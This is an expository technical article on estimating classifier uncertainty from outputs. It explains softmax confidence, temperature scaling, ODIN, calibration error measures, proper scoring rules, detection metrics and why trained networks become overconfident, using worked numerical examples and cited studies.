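# Estimating a neural network's uncertainty from its inputs and outputs: temperature scaling, softmax detection, ODIN and related methods

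## What a classifier's outputs show

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, and returns a probability for every class on the list. People use these probabilities to decide when to rely on the classifier. A hospital may pass a scan to a doctor when the highest probability is low, and a self-driving car may rely on other sensors when its camera network assigns no class a high probability. But the probabilities are often too high, so that answers given a probability of 90% are right much less than 90% of the time.

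Some remedies change how the network learns, and others train several networks and compare them. Post-hoc methods need less computation and leave a trained network's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. The post-hoc methods covered here use only the network's inputs and outputs. They may rescale the outputs to match observed frequencies, use the outputs to rank inputs from most to least trustworthy, alter the input slightly before scoring it, or replace the single answer with a set of candidates.

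### From input to confidence

A classifier that labels photographs as cat, dog or fox receives each photograph as a grid of numbers. Successive layers combine these numbers using the network's weights, and the last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and need not add up to a fixed total. For one photograph, they might be 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox.

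The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that for class k, with logits z₁ to zₙ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 64.7. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for fox (they add up to 0.99 because of rounding). The classifier's answer is cat, the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.84.

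Adding 10 to every logit, making them 14, 12 and 11, leaves the probabilities at 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Each exponential grows by the same factor, e¹⁰ or about 22,000, which cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits. Cat's logit is 2 higher than dog's, so cat is e² or about 7.4 times as probable as dog, regardless of the logits' actual values.

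Because the exponential grows fast, small gaps between logits have a large effect on confidence. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 6 lifts the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of classifiers' near-certain wrong answers to this growth.

The cancellation also loses information, because the probabilities don't reflect the overall level of the logits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network classified one photograph correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and another incorrectly with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. The logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which summarizes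 their overall size, was 32.49 for the first photograph and 14.08 for the second. Two hand-picked photographs don't establish a general rule, but they show that logits can differ widely when confidences barely differ.

### Three questions about the same outputs

A user might want to know whether that 0.84 is correct as a probability (calibration), whether this answer is probably wrong (error detection), and whether the photograph resembles anything in the training data (out-of-distribution detection).

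A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so it can't be checked on a single one. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a diagnostic system that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 70%. A doctor considering a risky treatment needs that figure to mean that about 70% of such patients have the disease. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the accurate networks of the time were poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident, and that dividing all logits by one well-chosen number, the temperature, removed most of the calibration error.

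Error detection uses a classifier's confidence to find individual answers that are likely to be wrong. The answers can be sorted by confidence so that a person can review, for example, the lowest-scoring tenth. Hendrycks and Gimpel presented this problem together with out-of-distribution detection and proposed the same simple score for both, the largest softmax probability, known in this role as the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

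Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training examples, for instance photographs of pets from one website. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from any other are OOD. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method for separating the scores of in-distribution and OOD images by combining a high temperature with a tiny change to the input.

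Inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. A meerkat is near-OOD because it belongs to neither class but resembles the training pictures. A photograph of a house number is far-OOD. Any label the classifier gives to either one is wrong. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is harder to judge, because the input is in some sense new but "ape" is still the right answer. Jaeger and colleagues think there is no good general answer to whether a detector should flag it. They argue that anyone who wants to catch a classifier's mistakes should test detectors on mistakes, and note that the usual OOD test rewards a score for letting through familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

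A classifier can mislabel a photograph of a bear as "ape" even when the photograph is in-distribution. Conversely, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier for cats and dogs may label an out-of-distribution image, such as an airplane, with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes either animal from an aircraft.

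In experiments, a method's success at calibration, OOD detection or catching errors on familiar inputs is weak evidence about how well it does the other two. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared a range of confidence scores and found that those that did well at calibration or OOD detection were not reliably good at catching errors on familiar inputs. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that popular calibration and OOD methods often made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

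### Why good ranking is not good calibration

Error detection and OOD detection need confidence scores only to rank inputs correctly, while calibration needs the values themselves to be right. In an invented example, a classifier gives 100 answers with confidence 0.95, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.75, of which 60 are right. The more confident answers are right more often, but the classifier is overconfident by 0.15 in both groups.

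Subtracting 0.15 from every confidence puts the two groups at 0.80 and 0.60, which match their frequencies exactly, so calibration on these answers is perfect. The subtraction doesn't change the order of the answers, so anyone who reviews the less confident half still reviews the same 100 answers and finds the same 40 mistakes. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.62 both before and after the subtraction. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives a short proof that applying a strictly increasing rule to the scores never changes AUROC, because AUROC depends only on which of two scores is larger and such a rule preserves that.

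A classifier can also be calibrated without ranking its answers. If it gives all 200 answers a confidence of 0.70, that confidence is correct on average, since 140 of them are right. But it doesn't help find the 60 mistakes, and AUROC falls to 0.5, the level of chance. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) reports a real example from a comparison of 21 classifiers on 30 two-class problems. One classifier ignored the input and always returned the overall frequency of the positive class. It had the best average rank for calibration and the worst for telling the classes apart.

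Whether a score must be calibrated or only well ranked depends on its use. Jaeger and colleagues note that a well-ranked score is enough to send the least certain 20% of cases to a person, or to set a cut-off that leaves at most 5% errors among the remaining cases. The user can find the cut-off on labelled examples without reading the score as a probability. Calibration is necessary when someone does read the score as a probability, for example to weigh the chance of a disease against the harm of treating it.

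The subtraction above changed the final confidence directly, whereas temperature scaling changes the logits before the softmax. With three or more classes, the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes. Temperature scaling can therefore reverse the order of two inputs with similar confidences, although it keeps each input's predicted class.

### What access each method requires

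Post-hoc methods differ in how much of the network's working a user must be able to obtain.

| What the user can obtain | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The top probability only | Ranking by MSP; withholding answers below a threshold; recalibrating that one number |
| The probabilities of all classes | Also temperature scaling and sets of candidate answers |
| The logits | Also scores that use the logits' overall size |
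| Gradients with respect to the input | Also ODIN's change to the input |

It may seem odd that temperature scaling, which divides logits, can do without them. The reason is the cancellation shown earlier. The logarithms of the three probabilities in the cat example are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. These are the logits 4, 2 and 1 with 4.17 taken from each, and a constant that is the same for every class makes no difference to the softmax, at any temperature. What nobody can recover from the probabilities is the 4.17 itself, and this is precisely the part that scores based on overall size use. (Rounding can spoil the trick as well, since a probability that prints as zero has no logarithm.)

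ODIN also needs the gradient of the confidence with respect to the input, which lists how much the confidence would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. Liang and colleagues compute it by back-propagation, which works backwards from the output to the input through the weights. This does not change the weights, but whoever runs the method must hold them or have an arrangement with someone who does. In principle, a user without the weights could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one value at a time, but this would take one extra query per value, or 3,072 for a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels.

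Limited access can make it harder to estimate a language model's uncertainty. Companies often offer these models only through an interface for sending and receiving text, and according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), many such interfaces withhold the probabilities of the words or word-pieces that the model produces. That paper calls methods that use these probabilities "white-box", while *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them "gray-box" and reserves "white-box" for methods that use a model's weights or internal activity.

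Other approaches to uncertainty need more than the outputs of a single network. Bayesian neural networks use a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set of values. Ensembles run each input through several trained networks. Hidden-feature methods use the activity of an inner layer, usually together with statistics of that layer's activity on the training data.

### Ambiguous data and lack of knowledge

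A classifier's confidence can be low because the data are ambiguous, as when a photograph is too dark for any expert to say whether it shows a cat or a fox, or because the network had too few examples to learn from. Collecting more data would help only in the second case. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, with a ruler. Repeated measurements of a table differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the ruler less noisy. The example for lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, is a training set of 100 dogs and one cat. The resulting classifier does poorly on cats, and more pictures of cats would improve it.

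A single softmax output does not separate ambiguity in the input from the network's lack of knowledge. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that, with four classes, an output of 0.25 for each could reflect strong but evenly balanced evidence or no evidence at all. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how an ensemble can sometimes tell these situations apart. Suppose three networks classify the same photograph. If each assigns one third to cat, dog and fox, all three outputs indicate that the picture is ambiguous. If one assigns a probability of 1 to cat, another to dog and the third to fox, no individual output indicates ambiguity, and the disagreement between them points to a lack of knowledge. The average output is one third for every class in both cases. A single fixed network gives only one such list of probabilities, so there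 is no disagreement to inspect.

Dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is a simplification. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers for using the two terms inconsistently and for more than two ideas, so it helps to check what a given study computed under either name.

Still, confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity has measurable effects. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, contain several objects, so more than one label is defensible. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet were, appropriately, much more uncertain about these photographs than about other in-distribution ones. But output-based scores separated the same photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

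## Measuring calibration and detection

A single prediction cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated, so calibration measures use groups of predictions, and the result depends on how the researcher forms the groups. Detection is easier to score because each prediction is either right or wrong and each input is either familiar or not. But the usual detection measures can be misleading when the cases a user wants to detect are rare.

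### Calibration of one probability or of all

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration for the confidence alone. If Ŷ is the predicted class, P̂ its confidence and Y the true class, then

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

Top-class calibration requires only that the predicted class be correct as often as its probability indicates. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, uses a stronger condition called full calibration. Among all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, each class must occur as often as the list indicates. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 photographs the probabilities 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and 60 show cats, 10 show dogs and 30 show foxes. The top class is calibrated, but the probabilities for dog and fox are wrong, so the classifier is not fully calibrated.

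A model's smaller probabilities can matter more than its largest. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of a long list of other conditions. Top-class calibration covers only the 50% prediction. Marginal calibration checks each class separately, so it also requires that a tenth of all patients given a 10% chance of the aggressive cancer have it.

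Full calibration is the hardest to check because, with many classes, hardly any two inputs receive the same list of probabilities. Most studies therefore report calibration only for the top class. *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (Thompson and Desai, 2026) proposes checking a summary of the whole list instead, such as its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly. On simulated predictions calibrated by design, the proposed measure approached zero as the sample grew, while an earlier entropy-based measure did not.

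### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To draw one, a researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten intervals of width 0.1, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Here is the calculation for 100 invented predictions that fall into two bins:

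| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With n predictions in all and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

which gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.10. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most. It ignores bin size, however, so a bin with three predictions in it can determine the result.

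A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out. If the upper bin held 600 of 10,000 predictions instead of 60 of 100, the two points would stay where they are, but ECE would be 0.006.

ECE does not penalize a model for giving every answer the same confidence. The model in the table is right 77 times out of 100. If it gave the same answers but assigned each a confidence of 0.77, both ECE and maximum calibration error would be zero, while AUROC would fall from 0.64 to 0.5.

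### How bins and small samples distort ECE

ECE is meant to estimate the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each exact level of confidence. Networks rarely return the same confidence twice, so a bin pools predictions with different confidences, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 might hold 50 predictions at 0.92, of which 49 are right, and 50 at 0.98, of which 46 are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin's gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.95 gives a gap of 0.06 on each side.

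Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also show that for any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They then recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images with increasingly many bins. With 15 bins, the usual number, the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

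Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such a model makes ten predictions in a bin, each with confidence 0.8. On average eight are correct, but a given sample may have seven or nine, which makes the gap between accuracy and confidence 0.1. The average gap is about 0.10 for a bin of ten predictions and about 0.01 for a bin of 1,000. Using more bins therefore reduces cancellation but increases noise, because each bin has fewer predictions.

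Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured the net effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers, calculated the true calibration error of each curve, and drew simulated test sets from the curves. ECE was too high or too low, depending on the number of bins and the sample size. Its bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because ECE cannot be negative and any chance deviation raises it. This is a problem because researchers use ECE mostly to check models they have just recalibrated.

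Detecting miscalibration can also take more examples than many users have. In one simulation, detecting a true calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 0.10 were reliably detectable. Roelofs and colleagues also used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers.

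The position of the bins matters too. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that modern networks are usually very confident, so one or two equal-width bins hold most of the predictions. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, and Roelofs and colleagues found them consistently less biased. Their estimator starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It agreed with the best estimate in seven of the ten cases. It assumes that more confident answers are never less accurate, but Berta and colleagues note in *CalArena* that real miscalibration need not follow such a simple pattern. Another method, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, estimates how much of each bin's gap is noise and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues found this better for models that are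 already close to calibrated.

Even with plenty of data, measured calibration error depends on which probabilities a researcher includes. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on a calibration set. On ImageNet it cut ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but when they computed the error for each class separately and averaged the results, it fell by only about a fifth, from 0.224 to 0.181. They also ranked ten models by many variants of calibration error. The average correlation between rankings was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.1 to 0.35 on handwritten digits. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another therefore means little without the exact measure, the bins and the sample size.

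### Smooth measures

ECE can also jump when a model changes only slightly, and more data does not fix this. For example, a two-class classifier that gives 50 cats and 50 dogs each a 0.5 probability of being a dog has zero calibration error. If the probability rises to 0.501 for every dog and falls to 0.499 for every cat, the gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency of dogs becomes 0.499 in both groups. The error is now almost one half, although no probability moved by more than 0.001 and the classifier has improved, since it now ranks every dog above every cat. Binned ECE jumps in the same way if a bin boundary lies at 0.5. *How Flawed Is ECE?* works out exactly where these jumps occur and uses the result to motivate a continuous measure.

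*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a different starting point, the distance from a model to the nearest perfectly calibrated one, measured as the average change in the probabilities. For the cats and dogs it is at most 0.001, because moving every probability back to 0.5 restores calibration. The distance cannot jump, because changing the predictions by some average amount changes it by no more than that amount, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains.

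*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the calibration distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem, though fast approximations exist. The number of samples needed to estimate the distance also grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) offers a practical substitute that replaces bins with weighted averages. Each prediction has a residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. At every point between 0 and 1, the method averages the residuals of all predictions, giving most weight to those nearby, and then adds up the absolute values over the whole range. The result depends on the width σ, which sets how far the weights reach. A larger σ lets more errors cancel, which lowers the measured error.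 The measured error equals σ at exactly one value, and SmoothECE is that value, so the user doesn't have to choose σ.

If d is the distance to calibration, Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE lies between d/2 and 2√d. This guarantee is loose, allowing any value from 0.005 to 0.2 when d is 0.01. Some looseness is unavoidable, since *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* shows that a measure based only on predictions and outcomes cannot in general do better than a quadratic approximation. Bins are still sensible in some cases, such as Błasiok and Nakkiran's example of Finnish rain forecasts issued only in steps of 10%, where each step can have its own bin. Other measures have similar names. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different Smooth ECE, with a fixed width of 0.01, and a separate "smooth calibration error".

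### Proper scoring rules

Scoring rules can distinguish a useful model from one that always outputs 0.77, which calibration measures alone cannot do. They penalize each prediction based on both the predicted probabilities and the outcome. A rule is proper if predicting the true probabilities minimizes the average penalty, and strictly proper if any other prediction gives a higher average. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that researchers first thought of such rules as a way to reward human experts for giving their honest probabilities.

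The two most common scoring rules are negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. NLL averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score sums the squared differences between each class's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no question, the single term (p − y)² is often enough, where p is the probability of "yes" and y is 1 or 0.

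For an event that happens 70% of the time, the average Brier penalty for stating p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is lowest at the true probability, where it equals 0.21, and rises to 0.25 at either p = 0.5 or p = 0.9. The absolute difference |p − y| is not proper, because its average falls from 0.42 at p = 0.7 to 0.30 at p = 1, so overstating the probability lowers the penalty.

The average value of a proper score is the sum of two parts, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, set out. Calibration error is the penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies. Refinement error is the penalty that would remain if the stated probabilities matched those frequencies, and it is small when the model separates the classes well. For the single-term Brier score, if c is the frequency of "yes" among inputs that receive the prediction p,

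average score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c).

For NLL, the first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the second is the entropy of the true frequencies. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits this way, and also expressed refinement error as the uncertainty of the outcome minus the amount the forecast resolves.

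The 100 predictions from the reliability diagram show both parts at work. Here the outcome is whether the answer was right, and each entry gives calibration error plus refinement error:

| Confidences | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 (original) | 0.006 + 0.168 = 0.174 | 0.042 + 0.513 = 0.555 |
| 0.85 and 0.65 (recalibrated) | 0 + 0.168 = 0.168 | 0 + 0.513 = 0.513 |
| 0.77 for every answer | 0 + 0.177 = 0.177 | 0 + 0.539 = 0.539 |

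Both scores are best for the recalibrated model, which has the same ECE as the constant model. The original model has a better Brier score than the constant model but a worse NLL. This is because of its nine wrong answers at confidence 0.95, each of which is penalized 3.0 under NLL but only 0.90 under the Brier score. In this form, the Brier score can never exceed 1, while NLL becomes infinite if a model gives the true class a probability of zero. Bröcker warned that there is no general rule for how a proper score will rank miscalibrated forecasts, since poor calibration in one may outweigh poor resolution in another.

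A single proper score does not show how much of the penalty comes from miscalibration, but it guards against rewarding uninformative models. For that reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used the Brier score and NLL as its main measures in a study of language models that grade answers, with ECE as a secondary check. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that SmoothECE plots made two recalibration methods hard to compare because the plots do not show how informative the predictions remain after recalibration.

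The split also gives a way to estimate calibration error without bins. Calibration error is how much the best possible recalibration would lower the score, which in the table is 0.174 − 0.168 = 0.006. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this from squared gaps to the absolute gaps that ECE uses. The method fits a recalibration rule on four fifths of the data, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been the test set once. Because no fitted rule is perfect, the estimate is too low on average.

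To get test data with a known calibration error, they fitted a separate model to the predictions and labels of real classifiers, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. For two-class problems and absolute gaps, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of V-ECE. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was still about as accurate overall as the default version of V-ECE. With more classes, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate, though it typically recovered only about 72% of the true absolute error. They also proved that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting. An estimate that errs low gives better evidence that a model is miscalibrated than one that errs high, but it can't be relied on to certify a model as safe.

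### Measuring detection

A detector gives each input a score, and a threshold turns the scores into decisions. If we accept only answers with confidence above 0.8 in the earlier example of 100 predictions, we accept 51 of the 77 right answers, a true positive rate of 66%, and 9 of the 23 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 39%. Moving the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the ranking probability described earlier, and is 0.64 in this example.

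AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold or depend on how common errors are. Ignoring how common errors are makes detectors easier to compare, but it can hide how well one will perform in use. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are errors or OOD, depending on the task. Recall is the share of all such inputs that the detector flags. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR about equal to the share of positives, while its AUROC is about 50%.

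AUROC and AUPR can rank the same results differently. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability to detect a classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. AUROC was higher on CIFAR-10 (93% versus 87%), but AUPR was higher on CIFAR-100 (62% versus 43%). Mistakes made up 5% of the CIFAR-10 answers and 21% of the CIFAR-100 answers, so random guessing would have had a far lower AUPR on CIFAR-10. Treating correct answers as the positives leaves AUROC unchanged but raises AUPR to nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 and to 96% on CIFAR-100. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which class is positive and how common it is.

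Studies of OOD detection often also report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Unlike AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones, FPR95 measures performance at one plausible threshold. Lower is better. A detector with an FPR95 of 35% rejects 65% of OOD inputs at that threshold.

The share of the detector's flags that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose that 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are OOD. The detector flags 65 of the 100 OOD inputs and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Only 65 of its 560 flags, or about 12%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, 93% of its flags would be correct at the same threshold.

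In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of the familiar ones,

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

A better FPR95 would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs at this threshold would raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct while the detector still catches 65 OOD inputs, it could raise at most 65 false alarms, so it would have to accept over 99.3% of familiar inputs. FPR95 does not show whether a detector can do that, so a user who expects OOD inputs to be rare has to test the detector at a stricter threshold.

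## Why networks become overconfident

Most classifiers learn by minimizing negative log-likelihood (NLL), one of the strictly proper scores described above. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model that reached the minimum would be calibrated. But training sets are finite, and a large network can learn to classify every training example correctly. After that, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy on new inputs does not improve.

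### How training raises confidence

Training changes the weights in many small steps that lower the loss. An example that the network already classifies correctly still adds to the loss, and wider gaps between its logits reduce that contribution. If further training doubled the logits of the cat photograph from 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2, the answer would still be cat, but the confidence would rise from 0.84 to 0.98 and the loss would fall from 0.17 to 0.02.

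On new inputs the same growth can do harm. Suppose a two-class network classifies all its training examples correctly but only 80% of new ones, and the gap between its two logits has the same size for every input. This is what happens as the gap grows:

| Logit gap | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 4.16 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

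Accuracy is the same in every row. As confidence rises, training NLL keeps falling towards zero, but test NLL is lowest when confidence is 0.80, which is the network's accuracy on new inputs. The network can't learn this figure from the training examples, because it classifies all of them correctly.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a version of this for logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single-layer network with two classes. They assumed noisy labels, so no classifier could justifiably be certain, and at least as many parameters as training examples, so some choice of weights fits every label. Under these conditions, gradient descent, the standard training method, makes the weights grow without limit while their proportions stabilize. The predicted probabilities approach 0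 and 1, the loss on new data grows without bound, and a calibration error remains. If training stops at the right moment, the calibration error tends to zero as the training set grows, but that moment depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues looked for features of network design associated with poor calibration. On CIFAR-100, the confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer residual network (ResNet), which uses shortcuts between layers to make such depth practical, was more accurate but far too confident.

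They then varied depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay. Making a ResNet deeper, or wider at a fixed depth of 14 layers, could lower its classification error but raised its ECE substantially. Batch normalization, which standardizes the activity inside a network to make training easier, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both high and low learning rates. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it directly counteracts the growth of the logits. In the 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Designers, however, had been reducing weight decay, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as their predecessors.

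Guo and colleagues observed this mechanism when they trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. They cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. Test NLL then worsened for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its answers. Anyone who chose which version of the network to keep by its accuracy would therefore have chosen an overconfident one.

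Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality". The weight-decay result is the easiest to connect to the mechanism, because the penalty limits the growth that raises confidence. They had no similar explanation for batch normalization and said its effect on the final predictions was hard to pinpoint.

### Whether size is to blame

One of the networks in the 2017 study had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) shows that overconfidence can occur even without a model large enough to memorize its training data, which is the common explanation for such gaps. The paper studies logistic regression on data that follows a logistic model, with far more examples than parameters. When the number of parameters d and the number of examples n are both large, the classifier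 is overconfident at every probability above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

The classifier is overconfident because its learned weights point in a slightly wrong direction. Inputs that receive the same predicted probability, say 0.9, therefore have a range of true probabilities, whose average is closer to one half than the prediction is. This result holds for logistic regression without a penalty on the weights. It also depends on the shape of the curve that turns scores into probabilities, and Bai and colleagues constructed another curve for which the classifier is underconfident at some confidence levels.

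Adding parameters can improve calibration, even though the ratio d/n seems to imply that it always makes calibration worse. In that model each parameter belongs to one input feature, so more parameters also means more complicated data. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of parameter count and data complexity by using a network whose first layer is random and fixed and can have any width. With almost no weight penalty, calibration was worst when the network was just wide enough to fit all its training labels. At that width, predictions made with confidence 0.75 were right only about half the time. Beyond it, extra parameters improved calibration.

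The weight penalty also affected calibration. The network was consistently overconfident when Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty to minimize classification error. Choosing it to minimize the loss improved calibration and left the network slightly underconfident at some widths. Both theories assume artificial, bell-curve inputs and networks that don't learn their own features, so the theories don't predict how a given deep network will behave. But they are evidence against any simple rule that a larger model must be more overconfident.

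### Newer image models break the trend

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested the supposed trend on 180 models from 16 families, using 79 ImageNet-scale datasets. The families included Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters in most earlier image networks. They also included BiT, a set of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections, and AlexNet, from 2012. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks from the 2017 study.

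Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error on ordinary images. For example, the larger of two ViT models had a lower classification error than the smaller one (11.8% versus 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017 versus 0.010). On altered or unusual images, larger models were better calibrated in most families. The small differences on ordinary images also depend on how calibration error is measured. The more accurate BiT models looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on how many bins Minderer and colleagues used for ECE.

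They judged how much the differences matter by calculating the cost to a user who either accepts a model's answer or pays a fixed price to refer the case to a person. Of two BiT models, one had a classification error 0.08 lower and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model cost less as long as the user referred no more than 70% of cases.

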